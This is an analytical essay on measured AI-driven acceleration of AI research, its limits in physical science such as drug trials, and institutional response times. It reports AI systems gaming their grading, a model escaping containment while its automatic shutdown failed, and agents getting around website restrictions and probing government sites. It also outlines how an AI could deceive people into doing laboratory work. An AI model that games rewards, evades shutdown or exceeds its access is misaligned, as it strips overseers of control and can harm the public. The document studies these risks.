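Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. It did this to avoid helping other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Even the complete evidence might not have settled the question, since METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

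Two other details affect how much to trust the assessment. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

Anthropic's own estimate was slightly lower. The company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, 2026). The private version of the report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. This small difference matters only because Anthropic has a policy threshold at 2. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*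 (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed their early warning threshold in July.

### Other explanations for the faster trend

The trend could have steepened for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of comments that its author still updates, points out that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index also began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's scores showed no similar acceleration until late 2025.

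On this account, Anthropic got the same boost from reasoning models as OpenAI, but a year later. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has sped up once, by a factor of about two. Epoch AI found a similar pattern across developers. Two straight lines fit the data on three of its measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models, though several upward-bending curves fit almost as well.

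This is the most serious rival explanation, and it fits METR's view that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. METR thinks AI has since become the main cause, but its reasons are redacted.

Alternatively, much of the change may have been a single jump. In early 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models more capable than its previous best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the data on public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos also fits the full data well, as long as the slope afterwards is 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump could therefore explain some of the acceleration, but not all of it.

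### What OpenAI's pretraining loss adds

OpenAI's data concern an earlier stage of development. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham used the company's figures for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. Each figure is a model's log-perplexity, a form of held-out loss, on OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

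That ratio is very sensitive to the earlier rate because that rate was so close to zero. If the loss had been falling by 0.03 a year instead of 0.022, the same recent progress would be a fivefold acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how it fits the trend. Still, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, would take under five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

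OpenAI may simply have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply a backlog of ideas and use computing power it couldn't exploit before. People could have done all of that work. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is certainly what happened.

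A comparison with Anthropic gives this explanation some support. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the change is smaller, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

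The loss data also don't match benchmark scores. Neither the Epoch index nor a similar one from METR shows a change in trend when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, so a model could score higher on benchmarks even if its loss barely changed. Kaplan likewise warns that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining.

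The evidence from OpenAI supports METR's finding about Anthropic only indirectly. Anthropic's finished models began to improve faster in late 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining did a few months later. AI assistance could have caused both changes, but each also has a plausible explanation in the company's own history.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's automation figures come closer to measuring the cause of the acceleration. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research work done with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures measure how closely people supervise the work, not how much faster it goes, and they leave out the speedup from AI in work that people still supervise closely.

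Part of the rise may be due to people being more willing to delegate, and two data points are too few to show where the trend is going. The table shows three ways to extrapolate it.

| What continues after August 2026 | When the share reaches 99% |
|---|---|
| The ratio of AI-led work to other work grows 35-fold every five months | April 2027 |
| The share rises by five percentage points a month | Late 2027 |
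| The remaining share halves every year | Late 2032 |

All three match the published figures exactly. The first describes a new technology that spreads along an S-shaped curve, and the last describes work in which each remaining task is harder to automate than the one before.

Direct measures of output also have problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Assuming the additional code is as good as the old, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) concluded from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

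Surveys give a wide range of answers. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of the work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. People may be finishing extra tasks that aren't worth much. METR had tentative reasons to think even the lower figures were too high. In the same month, METR (2026) judged that a survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small and earlier studies had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

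Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter definition. AI makes employees four times more productive if the company would do equally well without AI but with employees who worked four times as fast, in meetings as well as in coding. The article calls it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level.

### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling labour

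If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra now works at METR, but she took no part in the Anthropic assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

AI improves through both training compute and software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If total progress doubles to four units while compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, triple what it did before. Cotra estimates a software speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because of uncertainty about the size of the overall speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

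Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute have equal weights and σ is 1, research effort rises with the square root of labour when compute is fixed, so doubling research effort takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra therefore starts with a productivity gain of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the gain has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She thinks that after several months, researchers may need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI.

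That is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally report from using internal models. But the estimate depends heavily on the weight given to compute. If that weight is two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill calculated from spending, tripling research effort takes 27 times the labour. A 12-fold gain in labour would then make software progress only 2.3 times as fast. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and the staff reports support it only weakly because people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

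A tenfold gain here means that each researcher works ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less because they would duplicate each other's work. In Davidson and Houlden's basic equation, a company would need about 39 times as many researchers to triple software progress by hiring alone.

### One-time and self-sustaining speed-ups

A large speed-up can still fade. Suppose AI triples research effort overnight and then stops improving as a research tool, while research effort otherwise keeps tripling every year, as it has recently. If λ and β are both 1, software progress starts at three times its old pace, but the easy improvements also run out three times as fast.

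| Time since the speed-up | Software progress relative to the old pace |
|---|---|
| Start | 3 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times |
| 2 years | 1.1 times |

The company keeps an advantage, since its software ends up about three times better than it would otherwise have been. But its rate of progress returns almost to normal.

If progress has stayed at twice its old pace for a year, research effort has probably kept growing. Better AI is one possible cause, but AI may be getting better partly because training compute is growing. A speed-up is self-sustaining only if AI's improvements to software are enough to keep up the pace without more people or compute.

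Cunningham and colleagues' July 2026 model can be used to test this. If r is about 1, each additional point on the capabilities index has to raise research effort by roughly 15%, but their figures from earlier in the year gave only about 9%. METR's data allow a rough update. Anthropic's index rose by about 29 points in a year, so each point added about 8% if AI made researchers ten times as productive over that year, or about 9% if the 12-fold figure is right.

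These figures are little more than half of what the model requires, even though they are based on very large productivity gains. They also rest on generous assumptions: that AI gave no help at the start of the year, that points on the two versions of the index are equivalent, and that labour is the only input to research. If compute counts for half of research effort, the gain falls to about 4% a point. On this evidence, the loop was probably not self-sustaining over the past year, though the shortfall is smaller than the five-to-tenfold gap Naam estimated.

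The loop may be stronger now than the yearly average indicates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, infers that each new point on the index has recently added more to research productivity than the one before. The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on r. If r were 2 and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would be about 8% a point, which the loop might already have reached.

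Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings say about each.

| Stage | Davidson's view after METR's report |
|---|---|
| More capable AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour increases total research effort | Slightly stronger, but compute may still be a bottleneck |
| More research effort makes AI more capable | A bit stronger |

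Davidson thinks the report is strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. The doubling is evidence against the most extreme view of compute, that extra labour achieves almost nothing, but it doesn't rule out a limit at several times today's pace. Training compute grew throughout the period, so the data can't show how well new algorithms would work if that growth stopped.

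Doubting the 80% figure doesn't fully resolve the problem. Davidson argues that if progress has sped up and AI contributed little, then either other inputs such as hiring and experimental compute grew faster, or AI has become easier to improve for a given amount of effort. If AI has become easier to improve, automated research would produce more progress than he had expected.

### What forecasters conclude

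Cotra calls METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That would require the gain in research speed to keep growing as AI improves, and one year of data from one company can't establish that it will.

The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combined METR's doubling with the 80% guess and estimated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months before, even the project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

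The group focuses on when AI will become a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. The table shows when different methods predict this will happen.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
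| Extend Anthropic's automation figures | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the forecasters in the group now think this point will probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. The methods give fairly similar dates, but nearly all rely on data from Anthropic, so a mistake in those data could shift several dates at once. The first three methods don't assume that automation will speed up progress further. They give an early date for automated research but don't show that an intelligence explosion would follow.

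Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, puts it at roughly 20%. Even a 20% chance within about two years would be high enough to plan for.

Christiano, who argued for the slower view of takeoff in 2018, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His warning is about losing control of AI, and it doesn't depend on whether progress keeps accelerating.

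A broader panel expects much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed it would happen this century, the median answer was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute polled them in April and May, before METR's assessment and the autumn's mathematical results, so some might answer differently now. But some of the gap may remain, because excelling in every occupation is much harder than automating AI research.

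Forecasts of an explosion differ mainly on whether additional AI labour will keep producing faster progress without faster growth in compute. Someone who thinks it will can start from METR's doubling and expect several more, while someone who thinks experiments will become the bottleneck can accept the same doubling and expect the pace of progress to level off at a higher rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is some evidence for the first view, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks.

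The next year of data could help distinguish between the two views. If Anthropic's faster pace came from a one-time change, such as the arrival of reasoning models, its index should rise by about 29 more points by October 2027. If the pace steadily doubles again over that period, the index should rise by about 42 points. A larger rise would be evidence for a self-sustaining loop only if compute and staff had not also started growing faster. However, Anthropic's benchmarks are already close to saturation, so they may no longer show the difference.

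## Would faster AI progress speed up physical science and technology?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures measure how quickly AI models are improving, but a better model has no effect until someone uses it. The fifth step of the argument is that more capable AI leads to power in the world, through technology, money, weapons or influence. Physical technology is probably the hardest of these to speed up, because engineers have to build things and test them.

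### Three answers to one thought experiment

Cotra measures takeoff by how many years of technological progress, at the old human pace, happen in each calendar year. In her Planned Obsolescence essay, she supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in physical technology, and she describes three views of what would follow.

On the fast view, each advance in AI speeds up the next, and within months AI is far more capable than any human. Physical technology hardly changes during that time. The AI then needs only months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology (machines built with atomic precision). This view assumes that software progress alone can make AI that capable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI needs little time for experiments or construction.

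On the slow view, AI still improves AI, but the feedback becomes strong only once machines also do the physical work of making chips and running factories. The world would still become unrecognisable within years, but people outside AI companies would notice changes in physical technology before AI could do all of science.

Sceptics expect no takeoff. They think AI might make research modestly faster, or might only make up for ideas getting harder to find.

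Physical work limits the speed-up in physical science and technology, just as tasks that only people can do limit it in AI research. Even if AI made all the thinking instantaneous, a hundred years of progress could happen in one year only if physical work had previously taken no more than 1% of the time. Centuries of progress in a few months would therefore require AI to avoid or speed up nearly all the physical work too.

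The share of physical work differs greatly between technologies, and few people have tried to estimate it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes choosing one technology, specifying the number of AI workers and their tools, and then estimating how long they would need. It found only one public example of this approach, Damon Binder's analysis of a simple solar power system. Binder found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double such a system in weeks. This suggests that physical growth could be very fast once robots are plentiful, but the first robots would have to be built at today's speed.

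Epoch AI also points out that careful theory has sometimes been far ahead of engineering. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. The example also shows that a technology can take decades to build after someone has worked out the main idea, although few people were trying to build rockets for much of that time.

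### How much could AI work out from existing data?

If a very intelligent AI could learn the answers from data that people already have, it could skip many experiments. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is a well-known argument that it could. In the story, people are much more intelligent than today, and stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries about one bit a second. After seven weeks the people have about four million bits, which encode a picture of a universe with different physics. They study it for ten years before the next picture arrives. By the fifth picture, their theory predicts almost exactly what they see.

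Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. Even so, twenty perfectly informative bits could pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, and a photograph contains millions of bits.

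In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, the computational physicist titotal replies that most of those bits are irrelevant to the question. For example, a photograph taken with the lens cap on has as many pixels as any other but shows nothing. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that, even in a vacuum, each would move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. To measure this kind of force in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed a special balance with very heavy balls, shielded from the air. The difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's is even harder to detect. Astronomers found it in Mercury's orbit, where it amounts to about a hundredth of a degree per century.

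titotal also illustrated the article with pictures of an apple and some grass, and then revealed that both were computer graphics made without either theory of gravity. An AI that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Yudkowsky claimed that the AI would have the right theory among its candidates, whereas an engineer needs to know which candidate is right. A real AI would also start with all of published science, so it wouldn't need to rediscover gravity. How much it would speed up science depends on how many unanswered questions in chemistry, biology and engineering it could settle from existing measurements.

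Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede that even very fast minds would sometimes have to wait for results. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to a shopping trip, where a faster vehicle shortens the journey but not the time spent in the shop. Still, they expect an AI to find ways around much of the waiting. It could reinterpret old data, replace one slow test with many quick ones, combine several experiments in one, or build a device that works whichever theory is true.

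Their example of people removing such obstacles is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better equipment and methods. Starting with those methods might have cut the project to a small fraction of the time. But scientists had to build and test the better equipment, so a faster thinker would not have saved all of the first eleven years.

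Calculation can replace some experiments, but many exact calculations are far too large to run. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a crystal of table salt. Solving it directly for just 28 electrons, with ten possible positions along each axis, would mean storing about 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations, but the computing time for the more accurate ones rises steeply with the number of electrons. Suppose a rough method takes a minute for 100 electrons and a better one takes 100 minutes. If their running times grow with the third and fourth powers of the number of electrons, respectively, the rough method would take about two years for 10,000 electrons and the better one about 19,000 years.

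AI may well find better approximations. The faster algorithms that AI discovered in the autumn of 2026 are one reason not to treat today's methods as final. Another is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without solving that equation. But AlphaFold had to learn from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and knowing a protein's shape helps only a little in predicting what a drug will do in a patient.

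Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a similar argument about skills. AI became good at coding because the internet contains a huge number of examples of code, whereas for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help where there is no data. Reed therefore doubts that AI systems in an isolated data centre would work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease, however good they became at AI research. They would first need slow and expensive practice in the real world.

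This argument is more convincing for running a company or fighting a war than for chemistry. An AI with a laboratory can produce its own data about molecules without waiting for businesses to adopt it, though it can learn only as fast as the laboratory can run experiments.

### A drug programme, stage by stage

Drug development shows how much time faster thinking could save, because researchers have measured how long each stage takes. The durations below are from *Business Risk Mitigation in the Development Process*, a review of one class of cancer drugs that also gives typical industry times.

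| Stage | Years | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 | Thinking and laboratory work |
| Preclinical testing | 1 | Laboratory and animal tests |
| Phase I trial | 1.5 | Checking safety in a small group of people |
| Phase II trial | 2.5 | Looking for signs that the drug works |
| Phase III trial | 2.5 | Confirming the benefit in a large group |
| Submission to launch | 1.5 | Regulatory review and preparation for sale |
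| **Total** | **13.5** | |

Suppose, as a guess, that half of the discovery stage is thinking, such as choosing what to target in the body, designing molecules and interpreting results. If AI did all of this instantly, the programme would take 11.25 years instead of 13.5, a saving of 17%. A ten-year programme with the same proportions would take about 8.3 years. Even if discovery were all thinking, the 13.5-year programme would still take nine years, so drugs would reach patients only 1.5 times as fast.

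The trials and review take eight years in this example, and other estimates are similar or longer. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, found a median of 8.3 years from the first human trial to approval for 405 drugs that US regulators approved between 2010 and 2020. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites about 10.5 years for a similar period.

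Clinical development time rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), whose author is an executive at IQVIA, a company that runs trials. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) attributes the slow pace to recruiting patients, running the trials, and delays between one trial and the next. AI might shorten the delays between trials by preparing documents and helping companies decide sooner. Recruitment is harder to speed up. It took 16.3 months in 2025, so if three successive trials each took that long to fill, recruitment would take about four years in total.

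### What faster laboratories and trials would change

The next table adds further improvements to the 13.5-year example. Thinking is instantaneous from the second row onward, and the last two rows also keep the faster laboratory work.

| Assumption | Total years | Speed relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 13.5 | 1 |
| Thinking takes no time | 11.3 | 1.2 times |
| Laboratory and animal work goes ten times as fast | 8.3 | 1.6 times |
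| Trials and review take 984 days | 3.0 | 4.5 times |
| Trials and review take eight months | 1.0 | 14 times |

*Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, by Blekhman, describes a startup called Capable that announced a laboratory able to go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Drug design was the only one of the platform's six parts that used AI to come up with ideas. Blekhman attributes the speed not to the AI but to the company's decisions to build its own animal facility, get its procedures approved in advance and keep veterinarians on standby. Still, AI and a faster laboratory may be more useful together, since daily results help most if something can design the next experiment overnight.

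The 984 days in the fourth row is how long osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, took to go from first trial to approval. This was the fastest case Brown and colleagues found. Osimertinib received accelerated approval, which lets companies sell a drug on early evidence and typically saves about three years. The next fastest, a cystic fibrosis drug, took 1,043 days without accelerated approval. Its maker had already developed three other drugs for the disease, each of which took more than 2,000 days. Experience with a disease can therefore save years even when a drug still has to go through trials.

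The eight months in the last row is the clinical development time of two COVID-19 vaccines. The median for the infectious-disease medicines studied in *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* was 7.3 years. Vaccine developers overlapped stages that companies usually run one after another, and governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in. Infections were also so common that a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people appeared within months. Overlapping trials wouldn't speed up the development of a drug meant to slow dementia over several years as much, because researchers would still have to wait to see whether it worked.

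Better drug candidates would fail less often. In one analysis that the cancer-drug review cites, lack of efficacy caused 56% of the failures in Phase II and III trials, and safety problems caused 28%. If the success rate in one phase rose from 50% to 75% and the other phases stayed the same, companies would get 50% more approved drugs from the same number of candidates, though each drug would still take as long as before.

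Second, researchers can test a drug with a large effect more quickly. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. At the same rate of recruitment, 16.3 months of enrolment would fall to about four. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies partly on this point when he argues that AI could speed up medicine. Trials take a long time in part because many drugs have small benefits that are hard to detect.

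Progress can also be fast even when each programme takes years. Suppose AI lets companies start ten times as many drug programmes, each with the usual eight years of trials and review. Patients would notice little difference for about eight years, and then ten times as many new drugs would arrive every year. This would require ten times as many trial participants, and enough good ideas that didn't depend on the results of earlier trials.

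The time before a drug programme begins also matters. *Timelines of translational science* reports a median of 36 years from the start of a new technology to its first approved drug, with trials taking only about eight of those years. If AI made everything before the trials instantaneous, the whole process would be about 4.5 times as fast. AI could therefore speed up medicine considerably more than the 13.5-year example suggests, though much of the time before trials is spent on laboratory work too.

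### Evidence from laboratories and clinics

AI has clearly sped up some of the intellectual work in biology. Blekhman describes two systems that recently appeared in *Nature*. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses and proposes experiments, and Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, identified a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Both did in hours what usually takes a research team weeks or months. Early users of FutureHouse's newer system, Kosmos, estimate that it does six months of research in a day.

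The physical work still limited what researchers could test. A commenter on Blekhman's article points out that the laboratory working with Robin swapped some of the materials Robin had proposed for ones that were quicker to get. If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, most will go untested, and progress will depend on how well the AI ranks them.

The best clinical evidence so far is encouraging but limited. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small companies' drug programmes that used AI with similar programmes that didn't. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in Phase I, well above the rate for the others. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well, and too few AI programmes had finished Phase III to compare.

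If AI had only helped weak drugs get through Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II. They didn't, so the AI programmes had a better chance of passing both phases. However, the group was small, and companies that adopt AI early may differ from others in more than their use of AI. Most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule for a target biologists already knew about. That may explain why the advantage appeared in Phase I, which mainly tests safety, and not in Phase II, where a drug can fail because its target was wrong.

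Success rates across the industry did not change. This is weak evidence about what current AI can do, because the drugs in trials in 2025 mostly came from research that began years earlier. A large improvement in drug discovery in 2026 might not affect approvals until the 2030s. But anyone who expects AI to transform medicine within months has to explain how it would avoid this delay.

### A century in a decade, or slow diffusion?

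Amodei predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. This roughly tenfold speed-up already accounts for the time that experiments and trials take. In the 13.5-year example, it would leave about a year for trials and review, after the other improvements in the table. Vaccine developers have completed trials and review that quickly only in an emergency. The forecast is more plausible if biologists make many discoveries at the same time, and if knowledge counts as progress before it becomes an approved treatment.

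MacAskill and Moorhouse's "century in a decade" is an average across fields, so it could come true even if Amodei's forecast for biology didn't. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humans'. Once AI does about as much thinking as people do, total research effort should therefore begin to grow much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

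The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect its effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a useful product, and changing organisations to benefit from it. Factories gained little from electricity for about 40 years after the first power stations opened, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Blekhman compares AI with computers, which businesses bought in large numbers long before productivity rose in the late 1990s. Better hypotheses also can't remove the delays caused by grant applications, ethical approval and the training of new scientists.

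These precedents are good evidence about hospitals, universities and established manufacturers, but weaker evidence about new companies that organise themselves around AI from the start, which is where Roland found the improvement in Phase I. A sufficiently capable AI could also do much of the planning for a factory redesign, which electric motors couldn't. Builders would still need time to carry out the plan, and the owners would have to agree to it.

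Slow diffusion also offers little protection against a technology that is dangerous even if only one group uses it. A new medicine helps most people only after thousands of doctors adopt it, but a cyberattack can do damage the day one group learns how to carry it out.

### Which dangerous capabilities need little physical work?

An AI's discoveries could create danger directly, without the AI improving itself. How fast this happens depends on how much physical work is needed to put an idea to use.

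| Capability | What AI could do on a computer | What would still take physical work or time |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Find flaws, write and test code, and carry out the attack | Very little, unless the target is cut off from networks |
| Fraud and political influence | Write messages, hold conversations and run fake accounts | Very little, though people may not respond as expected |
| Biological weapons | Gather knowledge and give technical advice | Skilled laboratory work, materials and testing |
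| New military hardware | Design, simulate and write control software | Prototypes, field tests, factories and supply chains |
| Nuclear weapons | Help with design and calculation | Scarce materials and large industrial plants |

Cyberattacks need the least physical testing. An AI can try an attack on a copy of the target's software, see within seconds whether it worked and try again. The same kind of fast checking helped AI in mathematics. AI has already contributed to the sharp rise in reported software vulnerabilities. Attacks can also have physical effects, because computers control power grids, hospitals and water systems. However, attackers may not have an exact copy of the target, and defenders can use AI to find and fix the same flaws.

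Fraud and influence campaigns don't need a laboratory either, but a computer can't check persuasion as easily as code. Reed's argument about practice applies here, so an AI might have to deal with large numbers of real people before it became much better than existing propagandists. It could practice online with many people at once, which might take far less time than a clinical trial.

Biological weapons fall in between. They don't require industrial plants on the scale of a nuclear programme, so a small group might be able to work in secret, and good advice could reduce the expertise it needs. But living systems often behave differently from predictions, so somebody has to do laboratory work. An AI without a body could pay people to do this work or deceive them into it, as the humans do with the aliens at the end of *That Alien Message*. Each round of trial and error would still take time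 and give the people involved another chance to notice that something was wrong.

New military hardware takes longer because even a good design has to be built and tested. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most, and the best way to get such data is to build the drones and use them. The limits of design are even clearer with nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on producing uranium and plutonium, and someone with an AI that could design a bomb in an afternoon would still need that material.

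An AI can avoid some of this delay by using hardware that already exists. For example, new control software could make thousands of existing drones more effective in a single update.

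## Could human institutions keep up?

The last step of the argument is that AI advances faster than institutions can respond. One way to measure this is to multiply an institution's response time by the speed-up in AI progress. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law and AI progress becomes ten times as fast, AI makes what would be twenty years of progress at today's pace before the law passes. To fall no further behind than they do now, legislators would have to pass the law in 73 days.

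This calculation assumes a constant pace. If progress keeps accelerating while legislators work, they fall further behind than they would at that pace. In the case that Chan and colleagues calculated, software progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months. By then, software has advanced as much as it would have in 40 months at the starting pace, and a two-year bill introduced at the start is still seven months from becoming law.

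In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same arithmetic to the Cuban Missile Crisis. At ten times the speed, it would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks".

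Institutions would struggle to keep up if technology sped up but human thought and other processes they rely on did not. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold speed-up in technology to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Fixed schedules add to the delay. US regulators met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If progress were ten times faster, those 15 days would bring as much change as five months do now.

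The calculation shows how much AI changes while an institution acts, but not how much the change matters. After twenty years of progress, a law against letting AI launch nuclear weapons could be as useful as it was after two, but a law that lists particular tests for particular models would probably be useless.

### Response times in 2026

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. But someone, or some other system, has to notice the problem first. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set a target of 30 minutes for raising an alert after monitoring picks up worrying activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise they should pause the activity. The whole response could take an hour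 even if everything worked.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes on 20 September, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the shutdown had worked in 35 seconds, the incident would have lasted under 20 minutes instead of almost three hours. Other incidents took far longer to come to light. For example, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government statistics website in June, and the authorities learned of it only in September.

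OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. This was its second pause in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), and it expected to "hit pause" again. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

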